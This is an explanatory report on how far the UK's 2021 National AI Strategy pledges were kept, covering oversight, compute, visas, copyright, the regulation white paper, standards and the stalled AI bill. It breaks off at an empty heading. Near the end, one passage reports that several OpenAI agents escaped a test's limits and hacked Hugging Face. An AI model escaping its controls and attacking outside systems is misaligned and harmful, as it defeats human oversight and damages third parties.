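# The UK National AI Strategy of 2021 and whether its pledges were delivered

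## What the strategy promised and who was to keep count

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence, published on 22 September that year under Prime Minister Boris Johnson. Its sponsors were the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). Their secretaries of state, Nadine Dorries and Kwasi Kwarteng, signed the foreword, which announces a plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower". The strategy covers skills, research, computing power, data, visas, trade, defence, health and regulation. It is a statement of policy, so missing a deadline had no legal consequences. Pressure on ministers had to come from publicity, which required someone to track what the government had done and publish the results. The strategy also made promises about this tracking and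 publication.

The strategy grew out of an earlier plan, the AI Sector Deal. In 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI researcher Jérôme Pesenti reviewed how the UK's AI industry could grow, and in April 2018 the government and the industry agreed the deal, a package worth nearly £1 billion. According to the UK Government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*, ministers created the Office for AI to deliver the deal's commitments. The deal also led to the AI Council, an independent advisory group set up in 2019 with members from universities and from companies such as DeepMind, BT and Mastercard. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, drawing on more than 100 outside experts. It acknowledged that the government could not do everything at once, so it mainly asked for a national strategy that would set priorities and a time frame. The strategy published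 eight months later set a time frame, but it is doubtful whether it set priorities, since it contained several dozen actions.

The strategy makes three assumptions about the coming decade and matches each with a "pillar" and a goal. The first assumption is that progress in AI depends on people, data, computing power and finance, which the whole world competes for. The first pillar is therefore investment in the researchers, firms and facilities that AI needs, with the goal of more discoveries, and more kinds of discovery, being made and commercialised in the UK. The second assumption is that AI will become mainstream in much of the economy but will not benefit every region and sector without government action. The second pillar is therefore adoption, with the goal that the UK should get the highest economic and productivity growth from AI. The third assumption is that regulation has to keep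 pace with the technology, so the third pillar is governance, and its goal is the most trusted and pro-innovation system of AI governance in the world.

None of these goals includes a number. The strategy does not specify which countries the UK is being compared with in "highest", or whose trust counts in "most trusted". A chart in the strategy links activities to measurable outcomes, such as greater AI exports, a more diverse workforce and improved public trust, but it has no baselines or targets either. The government left nearly all measurement to indicators it promised for later.

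### How the pledges are written

The strategy contains two sets of actions that do not quite match. A summary table near the front sorts 39 actions by time, with 10 for the next three months, 15 for the next six, and 14 for the "next 12 months and beyond". Counting from publication, the first two deadlines fell around 22 December 2021 and 22 March 2022. The last group has no clear deadline because "and beyond" is open-ended, so the table sets clear deadlines for only 25 of the 39 actions. The other set appears in numbered lists of 12, 7 and 10 actions at the end of each pillar's chapter, which only occasionally give dates.

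The numbered lists mostly cover the same commitments as the table, with several rows merged into one action, but the two sometimes differ. The table schedules the evaluation of funding for AI firms within six months, by March 2022, while in the numbered list the government undertakes to report on it in autumn 2022. The table also includes an "all-of-government approach to international AI activity", due within three months, that has no clear counterpart in the numbered lists. Where two dates conflict, it seems fair to hold the government to the later one if it is also more specific.

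Whether a pledge can be checked depends more on its verb than on its date. Twelve of the 39 actions in the table begin with "publish", "launch" or "pilot", and anyone can check whether those were done. For example, the government pledged to publish a framework for its role in making data more available across the economy, and readers can check whether one existed on 22 December 2021. The pledge to "consider" which government datasets could be opened up for AI models is weaker, because officials would keep it even if they considered the question briefly and chose none. Pledges to "explore" have the same weakness. Other actions commit departments to continue what they were already doing, such as backing diversity in AI "by continuing existing interventions", and would fail only if a programme were cancelled.

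From here on each checkable pledge gets one of five verdicts:

- *Delivered on time*.
- *Delivered late*.
- *Delivered in changed form*: something appeared in place of the thing promised and does part of its job.
- *Dropped*: the government ended the work or let it lapse.
- *Not traced*: no public record of the work turned up. This is a weaker finding than *dropped*, since officials may have done the work and kept it to themselves.

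### The promised checks and what became of them

The government promised in the strategy's introduction that "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage would be out before the end of 2021. In the closing chapter, it also promised to publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals "to hold ourselves to account". The Office for AI would be responsible for overall delivery, and the AI Council, in a renewed and stronger role, would hold the government to account on the strategy's actions.

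The plan slipped first. The strategy promised it "later this year" in one place and "in the near future" in its last chapter. In 2022 Tom Rodden, then chief scientific adviser at DCMS, still described it as "due soon". Rodden's slides describe an action plan that would follow the government's Spending Review and set out how the government would monitor the strategy, "including the level of investment in AI". The UK Government published *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022), the 2022 progress report for short, on 18 July 2022, almost ten months after the strategy and eleven days after Johnson announced his resignation.

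Dorries and Kwarteng accurately introduced the report as "the first update of AI activity from across government". Under each pillar it lists things that departments had done or were about to do. Some correspond directly to pledges made in 2021, such as the framework on data availability. Others have little to do with them, such as the tax authority starting work on its own AI strategy and the Rural Payments Agency updating its crop map of England. The report has no entry for the review of semiconductors, the open repository of AI challenges or the national strategy on AI in health and social care, all of which the government had promised in 2021. It does not go through the actions one by one or compare any result with a deadline. On investment, it gives sums for single programmes and a total of £2.3 billion since 2014, the same total as in the strategy. The measurable plan counts as *delivered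 in changed form*, and more than six months late.

In its 2022 progress report, the *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan*, the UK Government gave no indicators but said it was "committed to developing appropriate metrics". It said that officials were preparing baseline data on the size of the AI sector and that it would return to this evidence in future yearly editions. In September 2026 the plan's landing page still showed a single publication date and no updates, so the yearly report was *dropped* after one issue. The indicators are *not traced*. From 2023 DSIT, the science and technology department that had taken over AI policy, did publish commissioned studies of the number of AI firms in the UK, their revenue and their staff. This is probably the promised baseline data, but it measures the industry and is little help in judging whether the government kept its pledges.

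Ministers went on reporting success without it. In a Commons debate in May 2023, the junior technology minister Paul Scully claimed "great strides" under all three pillars. As evidence, he cited money spent (over £2.5 billion since 2014), documents published, programmes launched and international meetings attended (Scully, 2023, *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework*). Some of these were pledges. But his only figures about economic results were projections, among them that AI could make UK GDP 10.3% higher in 2030, and they did not measure what the strategy had achieved in its first twenty months.

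The one hint that somebody did keep count is an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, which the UK's contact point added in July 2025. *National AI Strategy* (2025) lists the strategy as having been evaluated, but the results as not public. This is thin evidence, since the entry doesn't include who did the evaluation or when. If the evaluation exists, it still fails the test of 2021, because the point of the indicators was that outsiders could see them.

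The AI Council was an odd choice to monitor the strategy. The UK Government's *AI Council* page lists its aims as advising government, exchanging ideas, sharing expertise and working on the public perception of AI. The list does not include holding ministers to account. Ministers confirmed the members, and the Office for AI, whose delivery the council was supposed to check, served as its secretariat. Minutes of the AI Council (2023) show that the strategy was still on the agenda when the council met Viscount Camrose, the new minister for AI, on 26 April 2023. The council met for the last time on 21 June.

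DSIT dropped the stronger council 21 months into the ten-year strategy and gave its reasons in a notice of 7 July, the UK Government's *AI Council* (2023). Members' terms, of up to three years, were coming to an end, and the department would set up a wider group of expert advisers on all its subjects, which former members could join. The end of members' terms doesn't explain why nobody appointed successors. When an MP asked for the reason that October, Scully (2023) added in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* that the wider group would "expand the diversity of input on policy issues", and still referred to it in the future tense. There is a decent case for the change, since ChatGPT had transformed the subject since 2021 and DSIT had just created a Foundation Model Taskforce to work on the most capable systems. But neither statement gave anyone the task of checking the actions of 2021.

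The Office for AI lasted a little longer, moving into DSIT in 2023. On 6 February 2024 the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), told Parliament that the government would "no longer maintain the branding" of a separate office, because AI had become central to the whole department. Its work went to a new AI policy directorate. Perhaps not much changed for the people doing the work, and the OECD entry of 2025 lists that directorate as the body implementing the strategy, so *delivered in changed form* is the fairer verdict. The work did become less visible, because there was no longer a unit with its own name, public page and stated duty to deliver this particular strategy.

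How much the missing checks mattered is open to argument. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, concluded that a sister document, the National Data Strategy of 2020, "failed to gain momentum" because it lacked an action plan. Neil Lawrence, a former member of the AI Council, co-signed the foreword to ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* (2024). The case of the AI strategy is less clear, because departments delivered a fair number of its pledges with no indicators and, after 2023, no council. But the missing checks made it easy to let a pledge lapse quietly, since there was no official list that would show the gap.

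### Who was responsible

Responsibility for AI changed hands twice, and the country had four more prime ministers after Johnson.

| Prime minister | In office | Departments in charge of AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson | until September 2022 | DCMS and BEIS |
| Liz Truss | September to October 2022 | DCMS and BEIS |
| Rishi Sunak | October 2022 to July 2024 | DCMS and BEIS, then DSIT from February 2023 |
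| Keir Starmer | July 2024 to July 2026 | DSIT |
| Andy Burnham | from July 2026 | Cabinet Office |

Sunak, a Conservative like Johnson and Truss, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to bring the subject into one department. Starmer's Labour government added the teams that run digital government. Burnham, also Labour, then broke it up. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, science and innovation went to the business department and digital government to DCMS. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models. A new AI Taskforce next to the prime minister is to drive overall strategy.

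In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake. Dunlop grants that DSIT had little influence at first, but argues that it was just recovering from being set up when the decision was made. Being close to the prime minister may not help much either, Dunlop suggests, since the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments when it sat in the Cabinet Office. The officials who now hold AI policy are two reorganisations away from those who made the 2021 pledges.

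By then ministers had stopped pointing to the strategy. At the end of August 2024 an MP asked whether the government planned to update it. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied in September by citing the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was still in preparation. Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say whether the 2021 strategy was still in effect. Asked in December 2025 about a nationwide AI strategy, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, named the same plan, and an OECD analyst's entry of July 2026, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), describes it as the UK's central AI strategy document. Unlike the 2021 strategy, the plan has a count of the actions delivered. In the UK Government's one-year report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, ministers reported that 38 of 50 actions had been met, and a public dashboard shows progress on each one.

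## The compute review, the other economic pledges and the 2025 plan

The pledge on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, has had effects for longer than any other in the strategy's first two pillars. In 2021 the UK Government admitted that the country's infrastructure lagged, and it promised to publish a review within six months, by 22 March 2022, of how much compute the UK needed "to support AI innovation, commercialisation and deployment". Ministers could have kept this pledge without buying any hardware, so it makes sense to judge the review and the capacity separately.

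### The review

The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the consultancy Technopolis studied what research infrastructure AI would need. Their study was probably the closest match to the pledge, but a larger review soon overtook it. The web page for the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) went up on 13 June 2022, nearly three months after the deadline, and the review's independent panel reported on 6 March 2023. The pledge was *delivered late*, by almost a year if judged by the panel's report. The panel covered more than the strategy had promised, looking at scientific simulation and commercial cloud services as well as AI.

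Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired the panel. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) found that in November 2022 the UK had 1.3% of the world's compute and no machine in the top 25 of the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers based on results that operators submit voluntarily. It also found that existing facilities served AI users particularly badly. The panel blamed piecemeal purchasing and the lack of a long-term plan. The Government Office for Science had already called for better planning in September 2021, the same month the strategy was published.

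The panel made ten recommendations and asked the government to treat them as one package. They included a national plan with a body to coordinate it, an immediate increase in capacity for AI research, and an exascale supercomputer built in phases. An exascale machine performs at least 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) calculations a second, about 50 times as many as the UK's national supercomputer of the time. The government missed all the main dates the panel proposed.

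| Step | Date the panel proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource (public machines for AI) | Summer 2023 | Opened in July 2025 |
| First phase of the exascale machine | 2023 | Ministers cancelled the project in 2024 |
| Roadmap for compute | Spring 2024 | Came out in July 2025 |
| Full exascale machine | 2026 | A successor should open in early 2028 and may fall short of exascale |

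### The Edinburgh supercomputer and the end of ARCHER2

Funding seemed to follow quickly. The industry body techUK reported a £900 million commitment to exascale and AI compute in *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*, and in October 2023 ministers chose Edinburgh as the site of the exascale machine. Labour won the election of July 2024 and cancelled the project the following month. The two parties argued at length over whether the Conservatives had ever set the money aside, as Salmon (2026) recalls in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) attributed the cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges".

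In June 2025 the same Labour government revived the project with £750 million, which has to cover construction, five years of operation and a reserve for overruns. The new plan is less ambitious, and the auditors expect the machine to reach exascale only in the best case. It will still be much faster than the one it replaces, and will cost about ten times as much.

The University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, will run the supercomputer. According to EPCC (2026), the procurement began at the end of July 2026, a winner should be chosen in early 2027, and researchers should get access in the first quarter of 2028. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the beam that completed the building's frame. A new grid connection can take several years, and the National Audit Office found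 that the machine could start in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt connection at the site.

The delay matters more because ARCHER2, the UK's previous national supercomputer, has gone. Researchers used the machine, which was also in Edinburgh, largely for modelling and simulation. It was the 22nd fastest in the world when it opened in November 2021, but had fallen to 88th by March 2026. The ARCHER2 service announced a final one-year extension to 21 November 2026 (ARCHER2, 2025). Its successor will start in December 2027 at the earliest, more than a year later.

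EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, wrote that UKRI, the main public funder of research, had "inexplicably" decided to close the service before the new machine arrived. Parsons has a stake in the matter because EPCC operated ARCHER2, but the auditors, who have no such stake, concluded that DSIT and UKRI "were too slow to replace ageing supercomputers". Parsons sees one benefit in the delay, since scientists have had several more years to adapt their programs to the graphics processors the new machine will rely on.

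To address the gap, UKRI is funding a set of smaller machines that it calls National Compute Resources. It put £76 million into four of them and expected at least two to start in summer 2026 (UKRI, *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*). There are now six in the set. In August only the Cirrus machine in Edinburgh was running. It had recently more than doubled in size to 184,320 processor cores (Cirrus, 2026). ARCHER2 had about 750,000 cores, but they were older.

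A guide for displaced users from ARCHER2 lists test, academic and industrial access to Cirrus, and industrial access to a machine at the Hartree Centre. It lists no general access yet to the other four, in Birmingham, Bristol, Cambridge and London. UKRI's *Applying to use high performance computing services* tells environmental scientists who need a machine of that class after the closure to still select ARCHER2 on the form and describe their requirements, until UKRI confirms what will be available. UKRI told the auditors that it could limit the damage by prioritising people who would otherwise have used ARCHER2. That may work for the most important projects, but the total capacity for large simulations is clearly smaller than it was in 2021.

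### Isambard-AI and the target for 2030

AI researchers have done much better. The AI Research Resource consists of two machines, which researchers and small firms can apply to use. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 from Intel, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The first stage cost £250 million. In November 2025 Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful supercomputer in the world, so the UK again had a machine in the top 25. A year later it was 15th and Dawn had dropped from 92nd to 117th, since positions in this ranking fall quickly without new purchases.

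The consultancy London Economics evaluated the resource for the government and called the speed of its set-up "remarkable" compared with most public infrastructure. Salmon reports that 43 universities had run 414 projects on the two machines, and that about two-fifths of users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. Users who received free computing time are likely to judge it favourably, so the number of projects is better evidence than the survey. The evaluators also found that capacity had been sufficient during the period they studied, but that demand was starting to approach the limit.

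The government's target is to make the resource at least twenty times larger by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. In January 2026 the UK Government said it was "already making good" on this, citing the launch of Isambard-AI. That claim is generous, because Isambard-AI was already being built when Labour took office in July 2024. And if the target is measured from the resource's size in mid-2025, as Salmon describes it, Isambard-AI is part of the starting point and can't count as progress.

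In the same update, the government promised to buy equipment that would multiply Cambridge's capacity by six "by Spring 2026". In a written answer of 27 April 2026, Narayan gave the number of chips at both sites, and neither number had changed since July 2025. In June, the government's page still listed 1,024 chips at Dawn. The expansion may be under way, but the extra capacity was not yet available to users.

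The next purchase is also meant to help young British chip firms. DSIT's top official, Emran Mian, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that the department used to buy whichever chips seemed fastest, which would probably have come from one or two American companies. It now wants a system that accepts several kinds of chip, so that the British firms can win their first large customer. This could help them, but it also gives the buyers a goal besides speed and price.

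Even a twentyfold increase might not keep up with demand. In another study for the government, Technopolis forecast that UK demand for AI compute would rise roughly thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion hours a year on a standard Nvidia chip to 1.1 trillion. National facilities now meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute, so on these figures their share would probably shrink even if ministers hit the target. Forecasts like this are unreliable, and private clusters and commercial clouds will serve much of the demand whatever the government does. Universities depend more on the national facilities, which provide just under a third of the compute they use.

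The need set out in the 2021 strategy is only partly met. The UK now has a powerful public supercomputer for AI, which it lacked in 2021, but it currently has no national supercomputer for other work.

### The other economic pledges

The pledges on data, defence, visas and research had similarly mixed results. Documents already in preparation came out on time or a few months late, but evidence of the more ambitious schemes is harder to find.

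| Pledge | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on the availability of data | Autumn 2021 | Published in November 2021 | Delivered on time |
| Consultation on copyright and patents | December 2021 | Opened in October 2021 | Delivered on time |
| Defence AI Strategy | December 2021 | Published in June 2022 | Delivered late |
| New visa routes | March 2022 | Opened between April and August 2022 | Delivered late |
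| National AI Research and Innovation Programme | None ("12 months and beyond") | UKRI funded related work under other names | Delivered in changed form |
| Health and social care AI strategy | Early 2022 | No entry in the 2022 progress report | Open |
| Report on funding for AI firms | Autumn 2022 | No entry in the 2022 progress report | Open |
| Open repository of AI challenges | March 2022 | No entry in the 2022 progress report | Open |

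The visa routes are the clearest success, despite the delay. The strategy described one route for graduates of top foreign universities without a job offer, another for skilled recruits to fast-growing firms, and a third for companies transferring staff to the UK. All three opened within five months of the deadline. In 2023 the government also reformed the visa for entrepreneurs, removing the fixed £50,000 funds requirement. The routes have lasted, and in January 2026 the government reported that it was expanding those for promising graduates and founders.

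Whether the research programme was delivered is more debatable. The strategy set it five aims, from the mathematical foundations of AI to its adoption by business. It was meant mainly to link up a "siloed" research landscape through regional centres, with the Turing Institute as their hub. UKRI later funded many parts of this. In February 2024, for example, it announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs, some devoted to mathematics. But it funded them through separate grants rather than the single programme that the strategy described.

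The last three pledges in the table have no verdict because there is too little evidence. The 2022 progress report does not mention them. That is a bad sign for the health strategy and the repository, whose deadlines had passed by then, but it means little for the report on funding, which was not due until that autumn.

### Copyright

The government pledged only to consult on copyright, and the Intellectual Property Office (IPO) opened a consultation five weeks after the strategy appeared. The underlying issue, still unresolved after four prime ministers, is text and data mining, which means copying large amounts of material so that software can find patterns in it. Training an AI model normally involves this kind of copying. Since 2014, an exception in UK law has allowed it without the copyright owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research.

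In June 2022 the government announced that it would extend the exception to all purposes, including commercial ones. Developers would still have needed lawful access to the material, for instance through a subscription, but rights holders could not have opted out. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected strongly, and in February 2023 the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the proposal would not go ahead. The IPO then tried to get AI firms and rights holders to agree on a voluntary code of practice, but the talks had failed by February 2024.

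Labour tried again in December 2024 with a compromise. Commercial mining would be legal unless the owner opted out, and developers would have to be more open about what they had used. The argument for this is that developers can train their models in countries with looser rules, leaving British creators with neither payment nor control. The main objection is that an opt-out puts the work on creators, who may not know that copies of their songs or photographs exist on other people's websites, and there was no widely accepted technical way to attach an opt-out to every copy. For individual artists, this objection seems to me stronger than the argument for the compromise, but it seems weaker for large publishers that control where their work appears.

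The House of Lords opposed the government on this for months in 2025 through a data bill. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act left the exception unchanged but required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI by March 2026. By then the opt-out was no longer their preferred solution, and the 2014 rule was still in place after two attempts to change it. The government is testing licensing on a small scale through the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material that was being piloted with 12 institutions in January 2026.

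### How the 2025 plan took over

The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the new Labour government, which published it in January 2025 and took up its 50 recommendations. Much of it deals with the same subjects as the strategy's first two pillars: compute, access to public data, skills, visas for talented foreigners, and adoption by business and the public sector. It also returns to text and data mining, recommending that the UK's rules be at least as competitive as the EU's. Other parts are new, including AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and electricity, and a Sovereign AI Unit, which can put up to £500 million into supporting British AI companies.

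Ministers never drew much attention to the change from the 2021 strategy to the new plan. When Clark and Narayan pointed MPs to the new plan, neither announced that the government had withdrawn the old strategy. It seems to have lapsed in practice without a formal end.

In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. The introduction to the same update is more careful, saying that the government had "met our commitments against" 38 of them. A department can meet a commitment to start something long before the result exists. The twentyfold increase in compute, for example, is due in 2030, and the AI Research Resource had gained no chips since its launch. Either this action is among the 12 still open, or "met" can mean that work has begun.

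Other claims in the update have the same weakness. The UK Government credited five AI Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, yet it listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do, so most of the investment and jobs have probably not arrived yet. On skills, the goal is to train 10 million workers by 2030, but the government reports progress as one million courses, and one worker can take several. The health figures are more solid. AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans, which patients and doctors can already notice.

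Outside bodies have scrutinised parts of the plan. The National Audit Office examined research infrastructure, including supercomputers, and criticised the years of delay before the roadmap of July 2025. It gave DSIT some credit for setting clearer priorities since then. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that in July 2026 peers used an urgent question on the end of DSIT to press the new government about its AI funding and strategy.

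Several departments now share responsibility for the plan's subjects. The former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance chairs the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Beneath the taskforce, the business department has AI growth, investment and infrastructure, including the compute programme, and DCMS has digital skills, according to a ministerial letter described by Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. Narayan works across the business department and the prime minister's office. In September 2026, nearly two months after the break-up, ministers had still not assigned a "small number of policy areas" to any department.

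## The governance white paper, the Standards Hub and the missing AI law

The main pledge under the strategy's third pillar, governance, was a white paper on how the UK should regulate AI, due in early 2022. The strategy did not promise a law. A white paper sets out a policy, often before a bill, but has no legal force.

The policy under review dated from 2018, when ministers agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". Existing regulators were to deal with AI in their own fields. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority covers AI in banking and the medicines regulator covers it in medical devices. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, covers every sector.

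The UK Government defended this arrangement in 2021 on four grounds. First, it is hard to say what an AI law would apply to, because most harms from AI are extensions of harms that exist without it, and what counts as the AI part of a system keeps changing. Second, uses of AI vary so much that somebody would have to settle the details case by case whatever Parliament passed. Third, regulators had already begun to respond, which was quicker than agreeing one regime for all sectors. Fourth, AI arrives together with other changes, such as the dominance of large online platforms, and regulating a risky use as a whole is simpler than isolating AI's share of the risk.

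It also admitted four problems. Regulators might make contradictory demands on firms that work in several sectors. Their remits overlap, which makes it unclear who is responsible and can leave some issues uncovered. Regulation might focus too narrowly on prominent existing laws such as data protection, although the risks are much broader. And international bodies might settle the rules before the UK had a consistent approach of its own.

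The white paper was supposed to reassess the 2018 position in light of these problems. The government named three main options: remove existing rules that held back innovation without good reason, keep regulating AI sector by sector, or add AI principles or rules for all sectors.

All four grounds rely on an AI system having a particular use, and therefore a regulator. This works well for software that reads X-rays, but much less well for a general-purpose model, which can write code, give medical advice and plan a cyberattack, and whose developer may not belong to any regulated sector. Few people outside the field had used such a model in 2021, but the debate about an AI law is now mainly about them.

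### How the white paper works

The strategy's summary table set a deadline of 22 March 2022 for the white paper, which the government missed. In July 2022, on the same day as the 2022 progress report, it instead published a policy paper with six draft principles and a new date of late 2022 for the white paper. It missed that date too, during a year with three prime ministers. DSIT, then under two months old, published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, so the pledge was *delivered late*, by a year and a week.

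The white paper has no rigid legal definition of AI. It describes AI systems by two characteristics: they are adaptive, because they learn from data and can behave in ways their makers did not plan, and autonomous, because they can act without a person directing each step. Regulators should apply five principles to such systems:

- *Safety, security and robustness*: systems should work reliably, and their operators should keep checking for risks.
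- *Appropriate transparency and explainability*: people should know when an organisation uses AI and be able to find out how it reaches decisions, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
- *Fairness*: systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
- *Accountability and governance*: it should be clear who is responsible for a system at each stage.
- *Contestability and redress*: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

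Each regulator interprets the principles for its own field and enforces them with the powers it already has. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The Financial Conduct Authority would consider what fairness means under its rules on treating customers, the ICO would look at the use of personal data, and equality law would cover discrimination. If none of these laws applied, the principles would not create a new offence or fine.

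The government gave itself several central functions to keep the regulators consistent. Officials would monitor whether the framework worked, assess risks across the economy, look out for new ones, support trials in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, advise businesses and keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries. These functions were a response to the overlaps and contradictions the government had admitted in 2021, but they included no power to overrule a regulator.

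The government chose not to legislate at first because it thought strict requirements could hold back innovation and might soon be out of date, and that it could learn from a trial period. After that, it expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. This would have required them to take the principles into account but given them no new powers over companies. The government also thought it was too early for specific rules on the large models behind products like ChatGPT, which had come out four months earlier.

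The white paper took the mildest form of the third option, setting cross-sector principles but no cross-sector rules. It left enforcement to existing regulators, as the second option would have done. Despite its title, it did little to remove existing burdens, which was the first option.

### The criticism and the reply of February 2024

The most common objection was that the sectors do not cover everything. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, pointed out in 2023 that no regulator comprehensively oversees recruitment, where employers were already using AI to sift applicants. A rejected applicant might have a claim under equality or data protection law, but would first have to find out that AI had been used.

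The other common complaints were about powers and money. A House of Lords inquiry into large language models, which reported in early February 2024, called for the government to staff its central support teams faster. It also called for some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, and for a legal review of who is liable for harm, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

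By then the government's emphasis had changed. At a 2023 parliamentary hearing, a committee chair suggested to Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, that the white paper had been mainly about opportunities, but that ministers had moved towards safety and risk after setting up the Foundation Model Taskforce.

The government formally replied to the consultation on 6 February 2024, keeping the five principles and the sector approach. It offered regulators £10 million for skills and tools, asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, and promised a steering committee to coordinate them. About a dozen regulators published plans, so an equal split of the money would have given each less than £1 million. The government held off on even the "due regard" duty. Its main concession was to accept that developers of general-purpose models might eventually need binding requirements,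 and that every country would have to legislate once it understood the risks better.

The Commons science committee agreed with much of this in May 2024. Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* records the committee's conclusion that the sector approach was right. The committee also told the next government to be ready to legislate if the approach fell short.

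The gaps remained two years later, in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, devoted a chapter of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) to problems with existing protections. The chapter lists a lack of transparency, uncertain legal liability, the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm, and the lack of an effective remedy. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wanted a new law covering the entire AI supply chain and an oversight body "with teeth". Those demands go well beyond the white paper, which gave nobody responsibility for the supply chain as a whole.

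### The Standards Hub and the transparency standard

Technical standards set out how experts agree something should be done, such as testing a system for bias or managing its risks. Companies usually follow them voluntarily. Standards matter more where there are no AI-specific rules, because an engineer can't work out what to measure from a principle like "robustness". Most come from international bodies whose meetings go on for years, and small firms and charities usually can't afford to send staff as large companies do.

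The strategy pledged to pilot an AI Standards Hub by 22 March 2022 to coordinate British involvement in setting AI standards. In January 2022 the government chose the Alan Turing Institute to lead the pilot, with the British Standards Institution, which represents the UK in international standards bodies, and the National Physical Laboratory, the national institute for measurement. The hub opened to the public on 12 October 2022, nearly seven months after the deadline. The pledge was therefore *delivered late*, although it could be considered on time if the pilot is counted as starting in January.

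The hub runs a searchable database of AI standards, training courses, events and research. It outlived the pilot and held a global summit in London in March 2025. The government backed the pilot, but the hub's current funding is *not traced*. Its position became less secure in July 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, pressed the Turing Institute to concentrate on defence and national security. There is little evidence of whether the hub has changed the content of any standard, which was its purpose.

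The algorithmic transparency standard is a template in which public bodies describe the software they use to make or support decisions about people. The government published the first version in November 2021, so the pledge was *delivered on time*, and in February 2024 it made the template compulsory for central departments. Compliance was slow. The Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. The number of public bodies that now comply is *not traced*.

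### Labour's promise to legislate

The first serious attempt at an AI law came from outside the government. In November 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI authority that would look for gaps between regulators. The bill passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, without government support.

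Labour's manifesto for that election promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. This was much narrower than Holmes's bill and in some ways easier to defend, since it left the sector regulators alone and dealt with the developers they did not cover. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the intention, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. Ministers then postponed the bill several times. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that a plan to require testing before release had lapsed.

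The report came at an awkward moment, after several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026).

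The AI minister's answers did not commit the government either way. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, on 23 September and promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference, Narayan argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Narayan said that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Narayan was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

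The legal half of this argument is weak. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that the lawyer John Buyers called it an overstatement. Developers can lawfully train on material they own or have licensed, and those that copy without permission risk a lawsuit from the rights holder, which is different from a ban. The law on training also doesn't prevent people in Britain from using models trained abroad.

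### The October clause

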